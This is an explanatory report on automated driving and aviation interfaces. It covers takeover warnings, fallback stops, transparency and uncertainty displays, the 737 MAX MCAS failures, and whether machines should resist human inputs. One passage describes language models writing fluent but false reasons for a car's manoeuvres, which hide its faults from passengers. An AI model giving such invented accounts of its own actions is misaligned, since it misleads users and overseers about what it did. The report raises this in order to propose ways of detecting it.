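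Nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget, but the adaptive rule matched people's stated preferences better than a fixed 7 seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. However, most people had asked for more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done about as well.

*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take back control in a simulator, on rural and urban roads, while they typed text or searched for items on a screen. The researchers timed how long drivers took to press a red button on the wheel, which measured readiness rather than the first deliberate input. They also recorded gaze, brain activity, workload and driving performance. They recommend longer time budgets in heavy traffic at any speed, and for events without immediate danger in complex surroundings. They recommend shorter budgets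 for dangerous events in simple surroundings.

People may respond faster when given less warning, but designers should be wary of delaying a warning for this reason. If a car travelling at 100 km/h detects a hazard 12 seconds away and waits until 4 seconds remain, the driver loses 222 metres in which to respond. The car could warn the driver at once and use a more insistent sound to convey the danger.

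An adaptive budget also depends on predicting whether the driver is ready, and that prediction can be wrong. Liang and colleagues regard wheel and pedal sensors as well tested, but they describe gaze-tracking cameras as an emerging method that needs good light and a clear view. The driver monitoring camera in Ford's Mach-E could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. If the system wrongly classifies a driver as ready, an adaptive budget shortens the warning for someone who needs it most. A safer design would set a minimum budget for everyone and use predictions only to lengthen it.

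Whatever a rule requires, a car can't warn the driver before it detects the need to hand over control. It can predict minutes ahead that the driver will need to take over for a motorway exit, but it may detect a stopped vehicle late. It may detect a sudden cut-in only as it happens, so it must then brake or steer by itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest using longer-range sensors and messages between vehicles to get more warning.

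### Simulators and real roads

Almost all of the 129 studies took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. Takeover times recorded on the road are much shorter. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the mean of 2.72 seconds in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined.

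Manufacturers' records of this kind mostly come from test driving, in which a trained person watches the road, ready to intervene. That person is more like the supervisor of a partial automation system than a Level 3 driver absorbed in a film, so the records do not show that ordinary drivers will respond in about a second.

Response times measured in a simulator may be too long or too short. People may respond more slowly because a simulated crash hurts nobody, but they may also respond faster because they know a request is coming. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the request came within 30 to 60 seconds of the automation starting, after ten minutes of practice. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may correctly show the direction of an effect even when the number of seconds is wrong. On that view, a team can use a simulator to choose between two warning sounds but not to prove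 that 7 seconds is enough. For that, it needs records of ordinary owners responding to real requests, including the slowest responses and the requests that nobody answered. Until those records exist, the warning time should be longer than simulator results suggest. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers of its Level 3 system 10 seconds.

### How the car should ask

A takeover request should never rely on a visual signal alone, because a driver who is looking at something else can miss it. Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking. Vibration in the seat or wheel can reach a driver who is watching a film with the volume up, as long as they are touching the part that vibrates.

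Two kinds of signal together seem to be enough. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), which Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers who were talking on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual signal, 2.32 to a sound, 2.11 to both together, and 2.22 to both plus vibration. These differences are small compared with the variation between drivers, which was about a second. A third signal is still worth having as a backup, such as when a driver is deaf or a seat motor has failed, but it will not make up for too little warning time.

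The visual part of the warning should tell the driver what to do and why, in a few words. In their second study, with 29 people, Gomaa and colleagues compared a message in the driver's line of sight with one on a tablet beside the wheel. They recommend the line of sight for a driver doing a visual search in complex, fast surroundings, but note that someone absorbed in a phone may not respond to a message on the windscreen. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, signals that indicate where the hazard is had almost no effect on how quickly drivers responded, though they might help drivers choose the right response.

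The car can also remove some distractions. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, requires the car to suspend any on-board display the driver is using for other activities as soon as it issues a "transition demand" (the regulation's term for a takeover request). According to the United Nations, the regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. Blanking the screen also alerts a driver who is watching it, but it doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand, which adds the most to takeover time.

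When the car can predict a limit well in advance, it should give an early notice followed by a separate request to take over. The notice might say that the driver will be needed in two minutes, so that they can finish a message and sit up without taking over too early. The two signals must sound different, or people will learn to ignore both.

### When nobody responds

However long the time budget is, some drivers will eventually miss it, for instance because they are asleep. If 0.8% of takeovers took longer than 10 seconds, as in the calculation for the younger readers, a fleet that issued 100,000 requests a day with a 10-second budget would have 800 late takeovers a day. A longer budget makes late takeovers rarer, but the car must still be able to handle each one safely.

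Regulation 157 requires a car to be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly to a transition demand, according to the text published by MarkLines. The driver can override the system at any time. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds.

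Stopping protects the people in a car from hazards ahead but can expose them to traffic from behind. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes a crash in Florida on 6 October 2025. A Tesla Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 at about 9:25 p.m. when a lorry, trying to avoid it, clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports that a pickup hit the back of another stationary Model 3 just after 3 a.m. on 31 October 2025, on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, killing the Tesla's driver.

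Electrek matched both crashes to reports Tesla filed with the US regulator. The reports listed the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph. Tesla withheld the crash narratives and software versions as confidential, so nobody outside the company can tell why the cars stopped. Electrek suggests that the Florida car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a known problem with Tesla's system, or that the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car in place. Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died* reports that Tesla did not respond to a request for comment.

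Both cars had partial automation, and no public information shows that either was making a planned stop after an unanswered warning, so the crashes are not evidence against any particular fallback design. They do show how dangerous a stationary car in a fast lane is at night, whatever the reason it stopped. Cars approaching from behind may not brake by themselves, as the two Ford crashes showed.

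A stop in a live lane should therefore be the last resort. If the car can still drive, it should continue at a moderate speed to an exit, a lay-by or a wide shoulder. It can usually do this if it requested a takeover because its mapped area ends in two kilometres, but it may have to stop much sooner if it has lost its forward sensors. Designers need to decide in advance which responses each fault allows, and to limit the automation to roads where the car can reach a safe place by itself.

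The car should also start slowing down when it issues an urgent request, without waiting for the budget to run out. In the example at 100 km/h with a crash 194 metres ahead, steady, fairly gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared would stop the car about a metre short. Slowing at half that rate would give the driver about 1.2 extra seconds, and the car would reach the crash at 70 km/h instead of 100. Gradual slowing also gives traffic behind more time to react, especially if the car switches on its hazard lights. If the driver still hasn't responded once the car has stopped, the car should call for help, because the driver may be ill.

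Responsibility during those seconds is still open to dispute. FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Liang and colleagues expect manufacturers to blame drivers who ignore a long warning, and drivers to reply that the long warnings made them complacent. They think such cases will depend heavily on the cars' event data recorders. In the Tesla crashes, the company holds that data. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch regulator, which approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Regulators could require carmakers to disclose when the car issued a takeover request, what the driver did and why the car stopped.

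## What should the machine show about its actions and its doubts?

Before a takeover request, the driver may know little about what the car is doing. A more transparent machine could help by showing what it is doing, why, and how sure it is. Someone supervising a car in fog might want to know whether it is steering, whether it has detected the lorry ahead, whether and why it is about to change lanes, and how far to rely on it. Each answer takes up display space and time to read, so designers have to choose which to show.

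### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. It was too high, so the pilot at the controls selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to bring it down. But the crew had already set the higher altitude they would need if they abandoned the landing, and the aircraft began to climb towards it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control speed. The pilot believed the automatic throttle would still stop the aircraft from flying too slowly.

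The crew's target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103 knots and hit a sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to how the crew handled and monitored the approach. It said the contributing causes included the automation's complexity and its poor description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training.

The cockpit did display the change of mode, with the word HOLD at the top of the pilots' main displays and a green box around it for ten seconds. But the word didn't make clear that nothing was controlling the speed any more. A low-speed warning sounded about 11 seconds before impact, which left almost no time to recover.

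Better feedback would have shown the consequence of the mode as well as the mode itself. For example, the system could have given a sound and the words "speed not controlled" as soon as the throttle stopped managing speed. It could then have projected that the aircraft would soon be too slow to land safely. Even this might have failed, since the airspeed was on display throughout and the crew did not act on it in time. But a sound at the change of mode would have reached pilots who were looking out at the runway.

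The interface guidelines for autonomous systems in Endsley's 2017 review cover most of these faults. She advises designers to use few modes, make the current mode and state easy to notice, and keep the automation's behaviour consistent across modes. The 777's automatic throttle was inconsistent because it protected against low speed in some modes but not in others. She also wants displays to show what separate readings together mean for the person's goals, help people predict what will happen next, and let them judge how reliable the system and its data are. The guidelines draw on decades of research, but they leave open how much to display at any one moment.

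### Showing the mode in a car

Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, reviewed the displays of cars then on sale and argued that a driver should be able to tell with one short glance whether a function is on. They do not think displaying the SAE level would help, because drivers want to know whether the car is steering or controlling its speed, and whether it can change lanes or handle a roundabout, and they can't learn this from a level number.

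In the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class examined, a steering wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the steering function was on but not working properly. A driver who is watching the road, as the system requires, will notice this change only by chance. In some cars the automation could switch off with no sound, or with a sound only if the driver's hands were off the wheel, and the driver might find out when the car began to drift. In *Design guidelines for acceptable, transparent, and safe AVs in urban environments*, Merat, Lee and colleagues (2023) call this kind of unexpected disengagement a silent failure and note that many studies have found it harmful to safety.

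Carsten and Martens also distinguish two kinds of automation surprise. In the first, the car does not do something harmless that the driver expected, such as moving off when the queue does. In the second, it does something unexpected and alarming, such as speeding up just before a bend on a motorway exit because the slower car it was following is no longer ahead. A display can help with the second kind by showing the car's next action early enough for the driver to stop it.

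### The transparency model of Chen and colleagues

Jessie Chen and colleagues, working on robots for the US Army, proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model in 2014. An "agent" here is a robot or program that makes decisions. Like AI awareness, the model borrows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but it describes what the machine should display instead of what the person should know. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues explain the levels in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), and the table applies them to a car approaching roadworks.

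| Level | What the machine displays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | Steering and speed control on, moving to the left lane |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it considered | Cones close the right lane ahead |
| 3 | Its projections, the chance of success, and its uncertainty | Left lane clear for 800 metres, lane markings unclear after that |

Chen and colleagues treat the three levels as independent, so a designer can provide one without the others. Their 2018 paper added communication from the operator to the machine. If a robot shows that it planned a long route because of a reported roadblock, an operator who knows the road has reopened can tell it to ignore the report. Without the displayed reason, the operator might not realise that the plan was poor.

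They tested the model with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot on four versions of its display. When the display showed all three levels, participants understood the robot's reasoning better than with the first two alone, and they predicted its future state better than with either simpler display. Their workload did not rise. Adding symbols for the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit.

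Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, studied people managing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommended plan wrong. People chose best when the agent displayed its plan, its reasoning, and its projections with their uncertainty. They took no longer to respond, and their workload did not increase. In a later version of the experiment, which Chen and colleagues also describe, performance was again best with the fullest display, but people took longer to decide.

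People also said they trusted the agent more as transparency increased, although the agent was wrong equally often at every level. That would be a bad result on its own, but it is reassuring here because people also became better at accepting the good plans and rejecting the bad ones.

### Telling drivers how or why a car acts

Supervisors of unmanned vehicles may have many seconds to read a screen, but drivers often do not. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested 64 students in a driving simulator. They drove by hand, but the car braked automatically for hazards. When it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", which described the action. Another heard "Obstacle ahead", which gave the reason. A third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the last group heard no message.

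In a study by Koo and colleagues, drivers who heard only that the car was braking went over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing the action alone made drivers feel that the car was responsible, so they became passive, even about steering. Drivers accepted the system more readily when it gave a reason. Hearing both made them more anxious, perhaps because it was too much to take in at once. Koo and colleagues therefore recommend giving both the action and the reason in safety-critical situations and the reason alone at other times.

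This is weak evidence for such a specific rule. Each group had only 16 people, and the messages significantly affected only one of six measures of driving, with no significant effect on collisions. Drivers who heard only the reason had no fewer excursions than those who heard no message. The anxiety result is also doubtful, because the paper describes a scale on which higher scores are more positive but reports the highest average for the group it calls the least positive. The experiment does support the narrower rule that a car should not announce an urgent action without giving the reason.

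The timing of a message also matters. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, Koo's dissertation, reports four experiments, including two with a visual display in a real car on public roads. Advance messages made people less anxious and more alert, as long as the messages were short. DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* reports that University of Michigan researchers found explanations increased trust only when they came before the car acted. An advance explanation also gives the person a chance to object.

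### Showing uncertainty

A car can also display how likely it is to cope with the current conditions. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested this with 59 drivers in a simulator, where snow made the automation less reliable. For some drivers, seven bars on the instrument display showed how able the car was to keep driving itself. These drivers took over faster than those without the bars, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road.

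In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues varied the fog in a driving simulator. The 34 participants rode for 20 minutes at 70 mph in a car with conditional automation while searching for targets on a tablet. Only one group saw a display shaped like a heartbeat. Its rate rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, and the screen flashed red at each increase. At the end of the drive, in the thickest fog, the car requested a takeover seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

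| Measure | With the uncertainty display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to a collision | 2.77 seconds away | 1.64 seconds away |
| Hardest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first input | 2.09 seconds | 2.36 seconds (not a significant difference) |

People who saw the heartbeat didn't respond significantly faster, but they had a better idea of what was around them and steered more smoothly. As the fog thickened, they did less on the tablet and looked at the road more. The group without the heartbeat didn't change their behaviour, although they could see the same fog through the windscreen.

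The display also had drawbacks. Before the takeover request, people spent about 12% of their time looking at it, and they could have spent some of that time watching the road. They completed fewer tablet tasks even in clear air, reported more effort, and disliked having to keep checking the display. Kunze and colleagues suggest signals that people can notice without looking straight at them. A band of light at the edge of the windscreen or a vibration in the seat might work.

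The experiment also gave the display an advantage that a real one would lack. The researchers tied the heartbeat directly to visibility and put the failure where visibility was worst, so the display was always right. If the car had failed in clear air, the display would have shown a steady 50 beats per minute and wrongly reassured the driver.

### When a confidence rating helps

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested confidence ratings that were accurate but imprecise. Over 200 missions, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles with help from a program that was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the program also displayed whether it was "highly" confident (90% likely to be right) or "somewhat" confident (60%).

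The ratings had no overall benefit. When the program was less confident, students rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice, and the two effects cancelled out.

This makes sense because someone who has no time to check should follow the advice whether it is 90% or 60% likely to be right. Even at 60%, the only alternative is right just 40% of the time. The confidence rating changes the best choice only if it prompts a check that finds the mistake. In an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, those who saw the confidence rating were less prone to automation bias. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well simply by rejecting it.

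A confidence display is most useful when it separates situations that call for different actions. A driver can do little with a drop in confidence from 97% to 94%, so a signal that means "watch the road now" is more useful, provided the car gives it when it should.

### Calibrated trust

In John Lee and Katrina See's account of trust in automation (2004), trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Displays of the machine's actions and doubts should calibrate trust rather than raise it. Carsten and Martens point out that a driver who distrusts a very unreliable system is perfectly well calibrated, though the system is of little use to them.

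Lee and See add two further requirements, which Kunze and colleagues summarise. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in the machine's capability. A driver who trusts the car as much in thick fog as in sunshine has poor resolution. Only the people who saw the heartbeat display reported less trust as visibility fell, so the display improved resolution. Specificity means trusting each part of a machine according to what that part can do. The owner of a 2022 Ford Mach-E could reasonably trust it to stay in its lane on a motorway at 75 mph, but not to brake for a stopped car.

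To build appropriate trust, Lee and See recommend telling people about the automation's purpose (what it was designed for), process (how it works) and performance (how well it works). The Mach-E's manual fell short on performance because it did not mention that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at high speed.

Questionnaires are a poor way to measure trust. Carsten and Martens describe a simulator experiment in which many people intervened even though they had said the car could handle the situation, while others did nothing after saying it could not. Higher trust scores are therefore not evidence that a display makes anyone safer.

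### Product names and advertising

Drivers form expectations before they see any display. Carsten and Martens suggest that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" for a partial automation system may have contributed to the fatal 2016 crash in Florida. They also criticise other manufacturers' terms, including BMW's "partly or fully automated driving" and Volvo's "semi-autonomous", for adding to the confusion.

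In a survey that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2019, about 2,000 US drivers answered questions about the names of five partial automation systems. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. These drivers were judging names, whereas owners also learn from using the car. On easy roads, though, owners mostly learn that the system can handle the driving, which supports the impression the name gives.

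A name also works against resolution and specificity. "Autopilot" stays the same in fog and sunshine, and it covers both steering and the detection of stopped cars. If an advertisement shows a relaxed driver with hands off the wheel, a small grey symbol on the dashboard has to correct that impression each time conditions change. A better name would describe the help and imply the driver's duty, as "steering assistance" does. Marketing staff will find such names less attractive, which is a reason for regulators to set limits on names.

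### Does more transparency make people safer?

The evidence on transparency is mixed. Several reviews, including *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), have linked it to more accurate use of automation, often without extra workload. But Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies found no conclusive evidence that it improves task performance on average.

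Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. Many of the favourable results come from one kind of experiment, in which people choose a plan for unmanned vehicles and have little else to do. In the 2024 experiment, the students had up to 25 seconds for each choice. More transparency made them faster and more accurate, and lowered their workload. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) also found that transparency helped people use automated advice, while feedback on how well their trust was calibrated did not.

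Showing the automation's state and reasons had the opposite effect on pilots doing several things at once. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators did a four-part computer task with software that took over some of the work when it predicted that they were overloaded. The display included this information in only some sessions. It increased the aviators' workload, made them worse at monitoring the system and left them with a poorer understanding of the situation, without significantly increasing their trust. They trusted the automation more when they could choose whether to hand over a task.

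Vogl and colleagues recommend a plain display by default, with explanations on demand or in selected phases of flight. Their study suggests that reading an explanation is another task, which a busy person may not be able to take on. The study was small and used a simplified task, so it doesn't show that aircraft should hide their modes.

Transparency can also make people agree too readily. In the 2024 experiment, a fuller display helped students accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice, even though the program's mistakes were visible on the screen. They may have taken detailed reasoning as a sign of quality without checking it.

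Ambiguous detail can cancel the benefit of a good explanation. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment with RoboLeader, a program that recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. Some participants received only the recommendation. Others also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and they chose better routes and were less complacent. A third group saw both the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". This group did no better than people given no reason, probably because they could not tell whether hour-old fog was still there. The groups that performed worse also reported more trust. In a second experiment, in which people had more information about both routes, the reasons did not help anyone much and seemed to harm those who were prone to complacency.

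A display can mislead a supervisor even when what it shows is accurate. Carsten and Martens examined a Tesla display that drew the surrounding vehicles, the lane markings and the car's own position. It can reassure the driver that the car has detected everything around it. But a supervising driver most needs to know what the car has missed. Finding that out means comparing the display with the road, which takes the driver's eyes off the road for longer. They think such a display would suit SAE Levels 3 and 4 better.

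### False explanations and false confidence

An explanation can increase trust whether or not it is true. Language models can write a fluent reason for any manoeuvre, but if a model is given only the scene and has no access to the driving software, its reason is a guess. Suppose the car brakes because it has mistaken a shadow for a barrier while a cyclist is nearby. The message "Slowing for a cyclist" would satisfy the passenger and hide the fault. Engineers could replay the scene without the cyclist, and if the car still brakes, the explanation was false.

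Confidence scores can be wrong in a similar way. A score is calibrated if, when the software displays 95%, it is right about 95% of the time. Engineers can check this with recorded drives, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the recordings. In a hypothetical example, software that displays 95% might be right in 950 of 1,000 cases on dry roads but only 700 of 1,000 in heavy snow. Amodei and colleagues warned of this kind of misplaced confidence.

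The software's confidence score is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when a person most needs a warning, so designers should not rely on it alone. Separate checks can measure visibility, detect dirt on a sensor, or compare the current road and weather with the conditions in which engineers tested the car. The display could then read "Not tested in heavy snow". This is less precise than a percentage, but it is true and the driver can act on it.

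### What to show at once, on request or never

These rules suit people who supervise a machine or may have to take over from it. The evidence is stronger for showing the machine's mode clearly and keeping messages short than for any particular way of showing uncertainty.

| Information | When to show it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the machine is controlling | Always | One symbol or phrase, readable in one glance |
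| A task that the machine has stopped controlling | At once | A sound, and a few words on what the person must now do |
| An unusual action and the reason for it | Just before the action | One short message, such as "Braking, obstacle ahead" |
| A drop in reliability | When the person should do something different | A light or vibration that people notice without checking |
| Everything the sensors have detected | On request, if the person should be watching the road | A simple picture |
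| Detailed reasoning, rejected options and the age of the data | On request, when there is time to read | Text or diagrams, with the meaning of each item made plain |

A supervisor with time to study a plan, such as someone choosing routes for unmanned vehicles, should see the machine's reasoning and projections without having to ask. The display should also mark what the machine left out of its calculation, since people are poor at spotting omissions in a detailed explanation.

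A machine should never display a reason that its engineers cannot trace to the decision, or a precise confidence score in conditions where nobody has tested it. It should never use one label for two behaviours that require the person to do different things. It also should not display a general sign that all is well when it has checked only its own components, because a driver may take a green light to mean that the road is clear.

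## How should override and stop controls be designed?

A supervisor who can see on a display that a machine is about to make a mistake still needs a way to prevent it. An override replaces some of the machine's actions with the person's own, and a stop control ends the machine's actions. The person can use either one without waiting for a takeover request.

Designers have to decide whether the person or the machine prevails when they disagree, which inputs count as an override, what the rest of the automation does next, and how the person learns that control has changed. Suppose a car is steering itself and controlling its speed on a motorway when the driver turns the wheel to avoid debris. If a slight turn counts as an override, a resting hand could switch off the automatic steering by accident, but if only a firm turn counts, the driver has to overcome the wheel's resistance. The turn might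 also switch off only the automatic steering, and a driver who expects the car to slow down needs to know that the speed control is still on.

Boeing made poor choices on all of these points in the 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed near Jakarta in October 2018, and another crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019.

### How MCAS acted on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains that without a correction, these engines would make the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder. Pilots adjust the same surface to "trim" the aircraft,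 so that it flies steadily without constant force on the column.

MCAS activated only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were retracted, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) passed a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but a high reading from either one was enough to trigger MCAS under those conditions.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what happened on Lion Air flight 610, the first of the two crashes:

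1. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. It had a calibration error of 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*.
2. At take-off, the captain's column began to shake, which is a stall warning. The airspeed and altitude readings on the left disagreed with those on the right.
3. The crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds.
4. The crew raised the nose again with the electric trim switches on their control wheels.
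5. About five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.
6. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

The pilots' corrections allowed MCAS to act again. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the software reset itself when the pilot trimmed, instead of waiting for the angle of attack to fall as it should have. The faulty sensor still showed a high angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down again after each reset.

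MCAS commands could also add up, because each one moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, regardless of where the stabiliser already was. If a crew reversed only 2 degrees of each full command, the stabiliser would be 5 degrees out of position after ten commands. Eventually, the crew could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

### Why the crews did not recognise it

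Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement and treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency. The procedure for that emergency includes setting two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

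Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS, so the pilots did not have to deal with a shaking control column or airspeed and altitude alerts. "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," the NTSB's Dana Schulze said, HeraldNet reported.

MCAS also behaved differently from the fault Boeing expected pilots to recognise, which was a continuous nose-down movement. It stopped when pilots trimmed and started again later. The Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted by The Phnom Penh Post, found that the flight manual and training did not mention MCAS. When the Lion Air crew extended the flaps, they had no reason to know that this would disable MCAS. The alert that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

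The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and a different crew landed it safely. After the nose had been pushed down several times, they noticed the automatic trimming, and the captain turned it off with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again for the rest of the flight. This is the best evidence for Boeing's assumption, because the stop control worked once someone used it. However, the captain did not report that he had used the switches or that the nose had been pushed down, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2019). The next crew therefore took off without knowing about the fault. If the aircraft had recorded the use of the switches and alerted the maintenance staff, they would not have had to rely on his report.

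### Why the countermeasures failed

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revised procedure that told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches and apparently used them, but still crashed.

In the NTSB's reconstruction of the flight from preliminary data, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain only partly reversed this movement. He fully reversed a second one, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew moved the switches to cutout. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a nose-down position. It also disconnected the pilots' electric trim switches, so they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

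The crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data show two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the crew had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The cutout switches worked as Boeing designed them to, but they left the aircraft in a dangerous state and removed the quickest way to correct it. Pilots also couldn't stop MCAS by pulling back on the control column. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled this for MCAS because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling.

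### What the redesign changed

The table summarises the main changes that the FAA required before the aircraft could return to service.

| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | The software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| A pilot's trim input reset MCAS, which could then act again | Trim input only pauses MCAS, which cannot start afresh until the angle of attack has fallen |
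| Repeated commands could add up | One high-angle event allows at most 2.5 degrees of movement, and MCAS stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column |
| The sensor disagreement alert depended on an optional display | The alert is standard |
| Some rare computer faults needed a timely response from the pilots | A monitor detects and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands |

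Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required new training. The most important change is that a safe flight no longer depends on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Leeham News argues that correcting the reset alone would have made MCAS harmless when it activated by mistake. This is plausible because a crew could have reversed a single push, but that fix would have left the aircraft relying on one sensor.

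The redesigned MCAS can still run on one sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one occurred, the new limit would let MCAS push the nose down only once.

### The Texas crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a person inside. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's partial automation system. Data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. It went straight through a junction where the road ended and traffic had to turn right.

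These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* nevertheless states that the board blamed the driver, not the software. It also reports that he told police he had passed out. The data show how far the pedal went down but not whether he meant to press it. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy, a local news site.

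The 737 MAX repeatedly counteracted pilots who were correctly trying to raise the nose. In Katy, the car accepted a pedal input that no attentive driver should have made on that street. The preliminary account does not yet establish whether the car was still steering, whether its emergency braking could act, or what information it gave the driver after he pressed the pedal.

### Should a machine resist an input that looks mistaken?

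A driver who means to brake can hit the accelerator by mistake, feel the car surge, and press harder because they think the brakes have failed. A driver who faints may also leave a foot on the accelerator. A car with cameras and a map may be able to detect that the road ends ahead and that the driver is far over the speed limit. At 40 mph, the car in Katy would have had about a third of the kinetic energy it had at 70. Some cars already reduce power when a driver floors the accelerator at low speed with a wall just ahead.

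The main objection to resistance is that the machine can wrongly oppose a correct action. A driver may need full power to clear a level crossing or get out of a lorry's way, and a car that mistook a shadow for a wall could hold them there. In the 737 MAX crashes, software worked against the pilots because of a false reading. Resistance could also encourage overreliance.

Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to override the flight computer's limits. In normal operation, Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners block commands that would exceed certain limits, such as the maximum bank angle. Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier near such a limit but lets the pilot exceed it by applying more force.

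For cars, limited resistance to the driver's use of the accelerator seems better than full obedience or refusal. The car could hold back full power when two independent sources, such as radar and a camera, indicate a collision. It would give the driver the reason, and remove the limit if the driver released the accelerator and pressed it again. Someone who had fainted could not do that, and someone who thought they were braking probably wouldn't. But a driver stuck on a level crossing might not think of it either, so the manufacturer would have to test the design with people who had not been told how to remove the limit.

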